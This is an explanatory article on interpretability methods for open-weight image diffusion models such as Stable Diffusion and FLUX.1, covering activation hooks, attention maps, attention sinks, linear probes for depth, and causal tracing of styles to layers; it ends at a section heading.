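# Interpretability research on open-weight image diffusion models

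## What open weights let a researcher read and change

Image diffusion models are neural networks that turn random noise into a picture, usually guided by a written prompt. Interpretability researchers study which parts of the network respond to which words, where the layout of a scene comes from, and whether the network has stored particular training images. Much of this work uses Stable Diffusion, its larger successor SDXL, and FLUX.1 from the company Black Forest Labs. These models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, whatever the licence and whether or not the training images are public.

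*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) recounts how early studies searched the middle of the network for directions that edit an attribute of the image, and matched image regions to prompt words. It describes how later studies broke the network's internal vectors into sparse, nameable features, and it links such features into circuits, the pathways by which one feature influences another. All these methods require access to the numbers inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, contrasts such mechanistic evidence with behavioural evaluation, which judges a model from its outputs.

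### From a prompt to a picture

Given the prompt "a red bicycle against a brick wall", a text encoder, itself a pretrained network, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. FLUX.1 has two text encoders, T5 and CLIP. T5 supplies 512 token positions in the set-up that Mazur and colleagues use, and CLIP supplies a single vector for the whole prompt.

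Separately, a random number generator started from a chosen seed fills a grid, called the latent, with noise. The latent is a compressed stand-in for the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, a 512 × 512 image has 786,432 colour values, while its latent has 16,384 numbers, four at each of 64 × 64 positions. Rombach and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved diffusion into this smaller space because training a powerful model directly on pixels often took hundreds of GPU-days.

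The denoiser, the main network, now runs repeatedly. Each pass is a denoising step, or timestep. The network receives the current latent, the noise level and the encoded prompt, and returns an estimate of the noise. A sampling rule subtracts part of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner latent goes into the next step. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a variant known as rectified flow, in which training mixes a clean latent z₀ with noise ε along a straight line and the network learns the direction v of that line:

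```
z_t = (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε
v   = ε − z₀
```

Generation starts at t = 1, pure noise, and moves against v in steps until t = 0. In either variant, a decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran the SDXL base model for 20 steps, while SDXL Turbo needs one to four. SDXL Turbo is a distilled model, trained to reach in a few steps what the base model reaches in many.

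Most undistilled models also rely on classifier-free guidance. At every step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler amplifies the difference:

```
guided = out_empty + w·(out_prompt − out_empty)
```

The guidance scale w sets how strongly the prompt affects the image; 7.5 is a common value for Stable Diffusion 1.x. Guidance complicates experiments because each layer produces two sets of activations per step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and a researcher has to decide which to alter. Surkov and colleagues found that adding the same feature in both passes weakened its effect, so they added it in the prompted pass and subtracted it in the empty one. A rough calculation shows why this helps. If the feature shifts the network's output by δ, adding it in both passes moves the guided result by only δ, because the shift cancels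 out of the difference that guidance amplifies. Adding it in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the empty one moves the result by (2w − 1)·δ, or 14δ at w = 7.5. SDXL Turbo avoids the issue because it runs without guidance by default, and FLUX.1 dev avoids it by taking the guidance scale as an input to a single pass.

### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 1.x and SDXL use a U-Net as the denoiser, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent through a down-sampling path, processes it at a low resolution, and enlarges it again through an up-sampling path. Transformer blocks sit at several points along the way. SDXL Turbo has 11 of them, with names such as down.2.1 that give their place in the network. Each block contains several layers of self-attention (image positions exchange information), cross-attention, and an MLP (a small network applied to each position separately).

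Cross-attention is where the words come in. Let X hold one vector for each image position and C one vector for each prompt token. The layer multiplies them by learned matrices to form queries from the image, and keys and values from the text:

```
Q = X·W_Q      K = C·W_K      V = C·W_V

A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d)
output = A·V
```

Here d is the length of a query vector. The matrix A has a row for each image position and a column for each token. Each row sums to one and contains the weights for averaging the tokens' value vectors at that position. A block working on a 16 × 16 grid with 77 tokens produces a 256 × 77 matrix per attention head. The column for "bicycle", reshaped into a 16 × 16 grid, is a heat map of where the word had influence at that layer and step.

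A diffusion transformer (DiT) drops the down- and up-sampling. It cuts the latent into patches, treats each as a token, and passes the same set of tokens through a stack of similar blocks. In the version that *DiTailed* (2026) describes, a token covers a 2 × 2 patch of the latent, so a 512 × 512 picture in FLUX.1 has 1,024 image tokens.

FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are multimodal diffusion transformers (MM-DiTs), a design that *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser et al., 2024) introduced for Stable Diffusion 3. An MM-DiT keeps one stream of vectors for the image and another for the text, each with its own weights. In joint attention, each block computes queries, keys and values for both streams, concatenates them, and lets every token attend to every other. FLUX.1 has 19 of these double-stream blocks, followed by 38 single-stream blocks that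 process the joined sequence with one set of weights. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 double-stream blocks and no single-stream ones.

A word is harder to follow through an MM-DiT than through a U-Net. In a U-Net, every cross-attention layer uses the same text vectors. In an MM-DiT, as *Generative Models* (2026) points out, the text vectors change from layer to layer together with the image vectors. By the tenth block, the vector at the position of "bicycle" contains information from the image and from the other words, so a heat map for that position no longer isolates the word. The attention table is also larger, 1,536 × 1,536 per head for a 512 × 512 picture in FLUX.1, and the image-to-text part that corresponds to cross-attention is only one of its four parts. The prompt also enters through the CLIP vector, which, together with the timestep, rescales the activations inside each double-stream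 block.

### Activations, the residual stream and hooks

An activation is the vector that a layer produces at one position and one denoising step. To specify one, a researcher has to give the layer, the position, the step and, under classifier-free guidance, the pass. A four-step run of FLUX.1 schnell, the distilled version of FLUX.1, on a 512 × 512 picture produces about 350,000 activations, counting a single vector per block (57 blocks × 1,536 positions × 4 steps).

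Transformer blocks don't overwrite their input. Each sublayer computes an update and adds it to a running sum, the residual stream. For a cross-attention transformer block in SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues write this as

```
D_out = D_in + T(D_in, c)
```

where c is the encoded prompt and T is everything the block computes. A study can record the sum D_out, which contains the work of all earlier blocks, or the update T, which isolates the contribution of one. Surkov and colleagues chose the update because they wanted to know what each block is responsible for. Two papers that both report on "the activations of layer 12" may have recorded different things, and their numbers are then not directly comparable. The additive structure has a further use: with the timestep fixed, Mazur and colleagues can treat the state of FLUX.1 at any depth in the double-stream blocks as a sum of earlier contributions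 and ask how much each one supplied.

The tool for all of this is the hook, a small function that the researcher attaches to a layer. Whenever the layer runs, the software calls the hook and passes it the layer's output. If the hook returns nothing, the run continues undisturbed. If it returns a vector, that vector takes the place of the output. In simplified code:

```
saved = {}

def copy(layer, output):              # read
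    saved[layer, step] = output.clone()

def patch(layer, output):             # replace with another run's activation
    return saved[layer, step]

def steer(layer, output):             # add a direction in part of the image
    return output + strength * mask * direction

block.attach(copy)
generate("a red bicycle against a brick wall", seed=7)
block.detach(copy)

block.attach(patch)
generate("a blue bicycle against a brick wall", seed=7)
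block.detach(patch)
```

The first call records the block's activations while the model generates a red bicycle. The second generates a blue one but replaces the block's activations with the recorded ones. Every other layer runs as usual on its inputs, so if the bicycle comes out red, the block's activations were enough to determine the colour. If it stays blue, the colour information may pass through other parts of the model, or later layers may restore the blue from the prompt. SDLens, a library that Surkov and colleagues wrote for SDXL Turbo, supports this kind of copying and replacing.

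### Three kinds of access, and what an API withholds

Researchers can read a model's activations without changing the image it generates. Attention maps and linear probes require only this kind of access. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained to predict a property, such as depth, from the activations. Reading activations can show that information is present at a layer, but not whether the network uses it, and Barez and colleagues urge caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone. An image API, a paid service for using a model hosted by the company that offers it, returns the image but not the activations. Its users can study how images vary with prompts, but they have to guess at the computation in between.

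Changing activations during a run lets a researcher test whether a correlation is causal. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, as in the code above, and steering adds or subtracts a direction while the image is forming. Neither method changes the weights, so the next run is unaffected. API users can vary only the inputs and cannot switch off a layer, though the inputs have become quite varied. The hosted version of FLUX 3 Image Klein (Black Forest Labs, 2026) accepts up to ten reference images, and the model takes bounding boxes that control where elements go.

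Black Forest Labs also publishes the weights of this model, but its API adds two functions, "prompt upsampling" and "pixel restoration". Prompt upsampling expands the user's text, so the network may receive words that the user never typed. Pixel restoration keeps the unedited regions of an image exactly as they were, so someone who used the API to test whether the network leaves the background alone during an edit would partly be testing the restoration step. With the downloaded weights, a researcher can run the network without either function.

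A change to the weights lasts beyond the run and affects every later prompt. The most familiar method is fine-tuning, often with LoRA, which reduces the computation needed by training small additional matrices and leaving the original ones unchanged. More targeted methods solve directly for new values of W_K and W_V, the matrices described above that carry text into cross-attention, so that a word no longer produces its usual image. Such an edit can damage unrelated prompts, so researchers have to test those too. A company may fine-tune a hosted model for a customer, but without both sets of weights the customer can't compare the old and new networks layer by layer, and so can't tell whether fine-tuning removed a concept or only made it harder to produce with a prompt.

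### Why the seed has to stay fixed

The starting noise, which is set by the seed, strongly influences the image. The same prompt can produce a bicycle leaning left in front of a sunlit wall with one seed and a bicycle standing upright in the rain with another. If a researcher alters a layer and changes the seed at the same time, they can't tell which change caused a difference in the image. To support causal claims, researchers therefore compare images that share the prompt, seed, sampling rule and number of steps, and differ only in the intervention.

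A study also needs paired prompts to find where a model represents a particular property. Surkov and colleagues start two runs from the same noise with prompts that differ in one visual aspect, for instance "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same phrase with "bunny" in place of "pig". Because the runs share all of the noise and most of the prompt, differences between their activations mostly concern the animal. The researchers then move features from one run into the other and check whether the image changes accordingly. The pairing fails fairly often, because models ignore parts of prompts and the automatic masks that mark the relevant region can miss it. The researchers therefore inspected the candidates by hand and kept between 20 and 47 of at most 50 for each type of edit.

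A single same-seed pair of images shows an effect for only one sample of noise. To establish that a layer controls colour in general, a researcher needs to test many seeds, and to compare the intervention with a random change of equal size to rule out that any disturbance would have had the same effect. Judgments of the results can also be biased, since people who know what an intervention should do tend to see it. In ten of their experiments, Mazur and colleagues gave annotators same-seed pairs, one question and a closed list of answers, and did not tell them which image had been altered. An API that accepts a seed lets a researcher make some of these comparisons by changing the input, but not by changing one internal part while keeping the rest of the computation fixed.

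### The models available in late 2026

Researchers have plenty of recent models to choose from. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* code repository, the company released the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 dev in November 2025 and the smaller FLUX.2 klein family in January 2026. FLUX.2 dev has a non-commercial licence. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]*, the 4-billion-parameter klein model is under Apache 2.0, which allows modification and commercial use, while the 9-billion-parameter model has a non-commercial licence. FLUX 3 Image Klein followed in October 2026, with 5.6 billion parameters and the company's own FLUX Kommunity License. The company's newest model is less accessible. According to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), it is available through an API, and companies that want the weights can license them.

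The first version of Alibaba's Qwen-Image was a 20-billion-parameter MM-DiT under Apache 2.0 (Willison, *Qwen-Image*, 2025). Version 2.1, from September 2026, has 7 billion parameters. It runs on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020 (Martindale, *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, 2026), but no longer has the Apache licence (*Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*, Developpez). Alibaba released Z-Image under Apache 2.0. Tencent's HunyuanImage has a community licence that excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Stability AI's licence for Stable Diffusion 3.5 permits research and, below a revenue threshold, commercial use.

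Interpretability methods for diffusion models do not apply to every open-weight image generator. As Faisal explains in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (2026), Nvidia's first image generator, released for research use in November 2026, builds a picture token by token, the way a language model builds a sentence. It therefore has no denoising steps to compare.

Interpretability studies nevertheless concentrate on older models. *DifFRACT*, for example, appeared in 2026 but examines FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, both from 2024. Licences explain little of this, since even non-commercial ones generally allow academic work. Part of the reason is that a model from October 2026 is too new to have a literature. The tools already built for older models probably matter more. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned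 directions, on SDXL Turbo. The features these learned don't apply to FLUX.2, so moving to a new architecture means recording activations and training again. Older models also often need less compute, and new results on them can be compared with earlier ones. However, some findings may not carry over to newer models. A claim about the SDXL block down.2.1, for instance, has no direct counterpart in a transformer without a down-sampling path.

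### What the weights leave out

One advantage of Stable Diffusion 1.x over newer models is that its training images are known. Its developers drew them from LAION-5B, a public list of several billion image links with captions, so a researcher who suspects that the model has memorized a photograph can look for the original. For FLUX.2 dev, by contrast, the European Open Source AI Index, in its entry *FLUX*, records "No data source list found." Alibaba's technical report on the first Qwen-Image describes how the company prepared its data, partly with captions written by another of its models, but researchers would still need the images themselves to look for a memorized photograph. None of the other recent models named above has a known public training set either.

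Intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, are also usually missing. The final weights show what a network computes, but not when an ability appeared, whether it came suddenly, or which images produced it. Barez and colleagues devote a chapter each to studying learning over time and tracing behaviour to training data, and the methods for both depend largely on records of training. Black Forest Labs publishes its klein models both before and after distillation, which is a partial substitute because researchers can compare the two ends of that last stage of training. To get the full history, researchers have to train a model themselves, and in practice it has to be a small one.

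## Finding objects and depth with attention maps and linear probes

Researchers have applied attention maps and linear probes to Stable Diffusion since 2022. Both methods only read activations, so the main doubt about them is whether the network uses the information researchers find.

### Heat maps from cross-attention

Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which compute separate attention tables in parallel. Stable Diffusion 1.x has 128 cross-attention heads, so a 30-step run produces 3,840 small heat maps for every word, on grids from 8 × 8 to 64 × 64. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined such maps into one. Their method, DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), enlarges each map to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation and sums the results over all heads, layers and steps. To get a mask with a hard edge, it keeps the pixels whose total reaches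 a fraction τ of the maximum:

```
D_word[x, y]    = Σ (layers, heads, steps) upscale(A_word)[x, y]
mask_word[x, y] = 1 if D_word[x, y] ≥ τ · max(D_word), else 0
```

Tang and colleagues generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from the captions of COCO, a standard photo collection, and outlined the objects by hand. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together. With τ = 0.4, DAAM reached a mean IoU of 64.8% on the 80 object classes that COCO labels. Mask2Former, a segmentation network trained on those labels, reached 84.0%, and a mask covering the whole image scored 20.4%. On all nouns, including those outside the 80 classes, DAAM scored 60.7% and Mask2Former 32.5%. Words such as "running" and "blue" can't be outlined, so the researchers asked crowd workers to rate the maps for other parts of speech.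 The ratings were close to "good" for adjectives and verbs, and closer to "fair" for numerals and adverbs.

The maps also helped describe failures. Given "a giraffe and a zebra", the model often drew only one of the animals. It drew pairs of similar things correctly in 52% of images, against 61% for dissimilar pairs. The two words' maps also overlapped about twice as much for similar pairs (a mean IoU of 46.7% against 22.9%). The overlap may be a result of the failure rather than its cause, since both maps have only one animal to highlight when the other is missing. The evidence on adjectives is stronger because the researchers changed the prompt. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel. When they replaced "rusty" with "wooden" and held the attention maps fixed to preserve the layout, the shed turned wooden too.

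DAAM gives every head equal weight, although heads differ in what they respond to. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, ranked the 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by their relevance to animals and averaged only the top 30. On 100 generated animal pictures, the best mean IoU rose from 75.4% to 77.7%, while the 30 least relevant heads reached only 61.7% at the same threshold. The improvement over DAAM is fragile, because the researchers chose the number 30 on the same benchmark, and at that threshold both 20 heads (70.0%) and 40 heads (74.1%) did worse than plain DAAM. The difference between relevant and irrelevant heads is much larger and can help with diagnosis. Given a prompt about "a mouse and other office objects", the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. For the word "mouse", the animal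 heads highlighted the rodent, and the heads most relevant to electronics highlighted the device.

### ConceptAttention in FLUX.1

In FLUX.1, the vector at a word's position changes from block to block, so DAAM's sum over layers no longer follows one fixed word. Raw attention maps also cover only the words in the prompt. To find the sky in a picture whose prompt doesn't mention it, a researcher would have to add "sky", which could change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by running FLUX.1 schnell with extra tokens that read from the image without affecting it.

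The researcher first picks a few one-token concepts, such as "dragon", "sky" and "grass", and the T5 encoder turns each into a vector. In every double-stream block, these concept vectors c pass through the matrices that the block already uses for the prompt. They then attend to the image tokens and to each other. Leaving out the scaling factor, the calculation is

```
q_c = c·W_Q      k_c = c·W_K      v_c = c·W_V      (the text stream's matrices)

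o_c = softmax(q_c · [k_image, k_c]ᵀ) · [v_image, v_c]
```

The image and prompt tokens attend only to each other, as in an ordinary run, so the picture stays the same. The output o_c passes through the rest of the text stream's layers, and the method adds the result to a separate residual stream for the concepts. By the next block, the concept vectors have gone through the same kinds of update as the prompt vectors. The method requires no training.

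DAAM would now use the attention weights. ConceptAttention compares the vectors that come out of the attention operation. For an image patch, this output o_image is the weighted average of everything the patch has just read. The map is

```
map = softmax(o_image · o_cᵀ)
```

where the softmax makes the concepts compete for each patch. Helbling and colleagues averaged the maps over the last ten double-stream blocks.

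The researchers tested ConceptAttention on real photographs. They encoded each photo as a latent, added noise up to timestep 500 of 1,000, and passed it through the network. They used the 4,276 photos in ImageNet-Segmentation, which mostly show one central object, and 930 photos from PascalVOC that contain a single class. ConceptAttention received the name of the object and a few background words, and a patch counted as part of the object if its score exceeded the mean. The 11 other methods, none of them trained for segmentation, include seven that use CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and one that uses DINO, a vision network trained without text. The table gives IoU and mean average precision (mAP) as percentages. mAP measures how well a method ranks the patches without fixing a threshold.

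| Method | Network | ImageNet-Seg. IoU | ImageNet-Seg. mAP | PascalVOC IoU | PascalVOC mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | CLIP | 32.9 | 55.7 | 31.4 | 52.9 |
| GradCAM | CLIP | 40.8 | 71.6 | 44.9 | 76.8 |
| Raw attention | CLIP | 46.4 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 83.6 |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 81.6 | 56.2 | 84.8 |
| Rollout | CLIP | 55.4 | 84.8 | 51.3 | 85.3 |
| Partial LRP | CLIP | 57.9 | 84.7 | 51.4 | 84.9 |
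| TransInterp | CLIP | 62.0 | 86.0 | 57.1 | 86.7 |
| Raw attention | DINO | 69.4 | 86.1 | 64.3 | 88.9 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 78.0 | 45.0 | 83.0 |
| DAAM | SDXL | 64.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 88.3 |
| Raw cross-attention | FLUX.1 schnell | 59.9 | 87.2 | 54.8 | 89.1 |
| ConceptAttention | FLUX.1 schnell | 71.0 | 90.5 | 76.5 | 90.2 |

ConceptAttention leads in every column, though by less than the IoU scores suggest. On ImageNet-Segmentation it is 1.6 points ahead of DINO, which can't be directed to a particular object. On PascalVOC it beats raw FLUX.1 attention by 22 points in IoU but by only one in mAP. The raw maps evidently ranked the patches almost as well, and most of the IoU gap arose when the maps were thresholded at their mean. A test on 1,449 PascalVOC photos, including those with several classes, avoids that threshold by assigning each patch to its highest-scoring concept.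 ConceptAttention reached 51.4% on this test, TextSpan 38.1%, raw FLUX.1 attention 27.0% and DAAM on SDXL 11.0%.

Helbling and colleagues also tested variations of the method. On ImageNet-Segmentation, comparing the value vectors instead of the attention outputs cut the IoU from 71.0% to 29.7%, so the mixing that attention performs seems to matter. Stopping the concepts from attending to each other cut the IoU from 71.0% to 62.0%. The researchers suspect that attention between concepts pushes them apart and reduces redundancy. Later blocks gave better maps than earlier ones.

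The researcher adds the concept tokens for measurement, and ordinary generation doesn't use them. The scores show that FLUX.1's image vectors line up with its text vectors by subject, but not that later layers rely on this alignment to draw the object.

### Attention sinks

A large attention weight doesn't always mean a large influence. Each row of an attention table sums to one, so a head must assign all its weight even when no token is relevant. In language models, much of this weight goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts attention regardless of its content. Three studies from 2026 looked for sinks in image models and then removed or altered them.

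Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Stable Diffusion 3. In a middle layer, a head's strongest sink received on average about 9.5% of all attention, in a sequence of more than 4,000 tokens. They identified the strongest sink for each head and step and reduced its weight to practically zero. This hardly changed how well images matched their prompts on 553 prompts from GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, counts and colours. CLIP-T, an automatic measure of that match, fell by 0.0005, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

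Masking the sinks did change the pictures. In a separate test on 64 prompts, Wu and Summa masked the strongest sink across all heads of the layer and compared the result with masking a random token. Masking the sink changed the picture by 0.347 on LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is zero for identical images, while masking the random token changed it by 0.053. When they masked ten or more sinks, the pictures also scored lower on a model that predicts human preferences than when they masked as many random tokens. The sinks therefore influence which picture appears, even if a different picture can fit the prompt just as well. CLIP-T is too coarse to show whether finer details of the prompt survive, although a test with a visual question-answering model also showed no loss. Almost all the sinks were text tokens, but Wu and Summa did not establish whether they were padding or words from the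 prompt.

In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that FLUX.1 dev has recurring attention sinks at a fixed text position, at the border between text and image, and in the bottom-left corner of the picture. They selected the 50 heads with the most concentrated attention and compared three interventions by the average change in four quality scores. Discouraging attention to the sinks lowered the scores by 0.19%, setting the sinks' value vectors to zero lowered them by 0.71%, and switching off the heads entirely lowered them by 4.19%. The last drop could result from losing any 50 heads. In a control on Z-Image, switching off the top 50 sink heads lowered the scores by 2.36%, only slightly more than the 1.84% drop from switching off 50 random heads. Infinity-2B, which generates images autoregressively,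 depends far more on its sink. Removing its first token from the start cut its GenEval score from 64.6 to 11.4, whereas removing three sink tokens from FLUX.1 throughout the run only reduced the score from 67.1 to 64.8.

The results for Qwen-Image are harder to reconcile with the idea that sinks are dispensable. Its text encoder is a language model that wraps the prompt in a chat template, which places five template tokens after the user's words. Li, Li and colleagues report in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) that these five tokens received 76% of the attention that image positions gave to text on GenEval prompts. The template tokens carry little information when they enter the denoiser. When the researchers replaced their vectors with an average over 100 other prompts, the median similarity between the old and new images was 0.99.

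Inside the denoiser, however, the template tokens appear to hold the object's identity. The researchers ran the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" and copied the queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run for a growing number of attention heads. The apple turned into a banana once they had copied about 18% of the 1,440 heads, starting with those that attend least to the prompt words. It did not when they started with the heads that attend most to those words. Preventing the template tokens from attending to the image destroyed the apple within the first two blocks, while preventing them from attending to the prompt words left it largely intact. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the first block moves the prompt's meaning into the image tokens, the second block moves it from there into the template tokens, and later layers get it from the template tokens.

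This evidence is detailed, but it comes from a narrow test, a single denoising step of a distilled version. The researchers also switched off 288 of the 1,440 heads in the undistilled model. GenEval accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.5% when they chose the heads that attend most to the prompt words, but fell to 51.3% when they chose heads at random. They left the first fifth of the steps untouched, so the heads that read the prompt may still be essential at the start. Wu and Summa may have found a different result because their model's text encoders use no chat template, or because they removed sinks in at most three layers, so the other layers could compensate.

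Attention sinks are less of a problem when DAAM and similar methods are used to locate objects than when they are used to judge a word's importance. A heat map compares image positions for one word, so attention to other tokens does not by itself move the bright area. But the amount of attention a word receives is a poor measure of its importance. In Qwen-Image, the heads that attend most to "apple" seem to contribute little to keeping the object an apple. Unusual concentrations of attention can also accompany memorized images, which a later section covers.

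The length of a token's activation vector, like the attention the token attracts, does not show how much information it holds. In vision transformers built for recognition, tokens with much longer vectors than the rest, called high-norm tokens, often sit in the background and spoil attention maps. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, found no such outliers among the image patches of the diffusion transformers they trained, and only inconsistent ones in large text-to-image models. When they added registers, blank tokens that belong to no part of the picture, some registers became high-norm tokens, but the images still improved, most of all in models that work directly on pixels. The team then trained linear probes to identify the image's class from each register. Accuracy was about 2% for the registers with the longest vectors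 and about 90% for some shorter ones.

### Linear probes for depth and salient objects

Stable Diffusion learned from flat images without depth labels, yet its pictures usually have a consistent foreground and background. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked whether version 1.4 represents this geometry internally. They generated 1,000 images in 15 steps each and used two existing vision networks to label them. TRACER marked the salient object, the one that stands out to a viewer, and MiDaS estimated relative depth. After removing flawed or unsuitable images, they had 246 for training the probes and 371 for testing.

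A probe takes the output a of one self-attention layer at one step, a grid with c numbers at each position. It multiplies each position by the same small matrix W and enlarges the result to 512 × 512 pixels:

```
salient object:   p = softmax(upscale(a·W))      W has c × 2 entries
depth:            d = upscale(a·W)               W has c × 1 entries
```

The largest layers have c = 1,280, so a depth probe has at most 1,280 weights. Because it applies the same weights at every position in the image, it can't memorize where objects tend to be. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps.

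The researchers scored the object masks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, and the depth maps with root mean squared error (RMSE). At the last step, the probes on the up-sampling path reached an average Dice of 0.85 and a depth RMSE of about 0.47 to 0.50. Because a probe with many inputs can find accidental patterns, they also trained probes on a copy of the network with random weights. Those probes reached at best a Dice of 0.30 and an RMSE of 0.95, so the object and depth information depends on what the model learned. The labels were estimated by other networks, so the Dice score measures agreement with TRACER rather than with human outlines.

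The probes could read most of the information early. At step 5 of 15, the average Dice was already 0.84 and the RMSE 0.53, even though the image was still mostly noise and the labels came from the finished picture. MiDaS, applied to the partly denoised pictures, failed until about step 11. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the latent alone would have been enough by probing the self-attention layer of the autoencoder that converts between latents and pixels. At step 5, this gave a Dice of only 0.15 and an RMSE of 0.96. The denoiser must therefore have computed much of the layout itself, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

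### Which layers and noise levels carry which information

Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram report in *Revelio* (ICCV 2025) that finer properties turn up in different places from coarse ones like depth and foreground. They added a chosen amount of noise to photographs and passed them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt. They then trained a small classifier on the activations of one layer to name what the photo showed.

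With little noise (timestep 25 of 1,000), cat and dog breeds could be identified with 70.0% accuracy from features at the bottleneck, the U-Net's lowest-resolution stage. Accuracy was 88.6% at a stage partway along the up-sampling path and dropped sharply in later stages. The researchers suggest that the last stages keep less general information because they specialize in producing the output. For Caltech-101, whose categories include sailing ships and elephants, accuracy at the bottleneck was much closer to that of the best layer, presumably because an object's outline is enough to tell such categories apart. In a diffusion transformer, accuracy also peaked in the middle, reaching 88.6% for breeds at block 14.

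Kim and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations and looked at the ten images that activated each feature most. They measured how mixed these images were by the standard deviation of their class labels, so a lower score means a purer feature. For pets, the up-sampling stage had the purest features, with a score of 8.6 against 9.5 for the bottleneck. For Caltech-101, the bottleneck had purer features than the up-sampling stage, with a score of 9.4 against 21.3. These scores need some caution because class numbers are arbitrary, so unrelated classes can have neighbouring numbers. The pet scores do match the classifier result that breeds are easiest to read partway up the network.

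The best noise level also depends on the property. Kim and colleagues found the purest pet features at timestep 25 and the purest Caltech-101 features at timestep 200, while ConceptAttention worked best around the middle of the schedule. These results are compatible because moderate noise hides the fur and ears that distinguish two breeds but leaves an elephant's shape visible. Chen and colleagues' early steps are a different case because the model is creating a layout from noise instead of recognizing one in a photograph.

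Kim and colleagues' classifier is more powerful than a linear probe. It has four convolutional layers and about 40 million parameters, so it can do substantial computation itself. Its high accuracy shows that the layer contains enough information to work out the breed. High accuracy from a linear probe would also show that this information is available in a simple form.

### Does the network use what a probe can read?

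Even an accurate probe may decode information that the model doesn't use. An activation can contain information about depth or breed as a by-product of something else, and that information may have no effect on later layers.

To test whether Stable Diffusion uses its depth and object information, Chen and colleagues intervened on its activations using the probes they had already trained. They shifted the salient object's mask 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. Keeping the probe fixed, they adjusted the layer's activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the shifted mask, then put the adjusted activations back and let generation continue with the same prompt and starting noise. They did this in the self-attention layers of the up-sampling path during the first five steps. For depth, they shifted the depth map and intervened in all self-attention layers during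 the first three steps.

The researchers tried five shifts for each of the 371 test images. The median Dice between the shifted mask and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. For depth, the median RMSE against the shifted map fell from 1.02 to 0.63. In one series, they moved a motorbike across the scene by editing only the activations.

The objects moved towards the chosen positions, which would be unlikely if the edits were merely disruptive, so the activations in these layers help to determine the layout. The experiment is weaker evidence about the particular direction that the probe found, because it compared the edited pictures only with unedited ones and didn't test random edits of the same size. The optimizer, Adam, also rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so the edits could stray from the probe's direction and alter other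 information that later layers may also respond to.

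## Tracing styles and objects to layers, then editing those layers

Chen and colleagues moved objects by editing activations, but they chose the layers in advance. Researchers use causal tracing to look for the layers that affect one property of an image, such as an artist's style. If a single layer produced swirling brushwork in response to the words "Van Gogh", a small change to its weights might remove the style without changing anything else. Researchers have looked for such layers in early Stable Diffusion models, in SDXL and DeepFloyd, and in diffusion transformers.

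### Causal tracing in early Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing from research on language models. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, although their own follow-up refers to it as 1.5. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the method compares three runs:

```
clean:      ordinary prompt                              → house in Van Gogh's style
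corrupted:  random noise added to the "Van Gogh" vectors → style missing
restored:   corrupted prompt, but one layer's activations
            copied from the clean run at every step      → does the style return?
```

The researchers repeated the restored run for each of the U-Net's 70 layers and each of the CLIP text encoder's 24 layers, restoring one token position at a time in the text encoder. They gave each picture a CLIP score, which measures how similar CLIP rates the picture and the original caption. To set a threshold for this score, they asked people whether restored pictures matched their captions, using ten prompts per attribute. They then applied the threshold to a larger set of prompts, which for style consisted of 560 prompts combining 80 objects with seven artists or movements.

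Many layers in the U-Net could recover an attribute when restored. Most were on the up-sampling path, but which layers worked depended on the attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer recovered style but not objects, colours or actions, while restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle block recovered only actions. Most cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, had little effect.

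By contrast, only one layer in the text encoder restored the picture: the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject ("Gogh"). This was true for style, objects, colours and actions. Similar experiments on language models had pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network.

### Why a restored layer need not store the style

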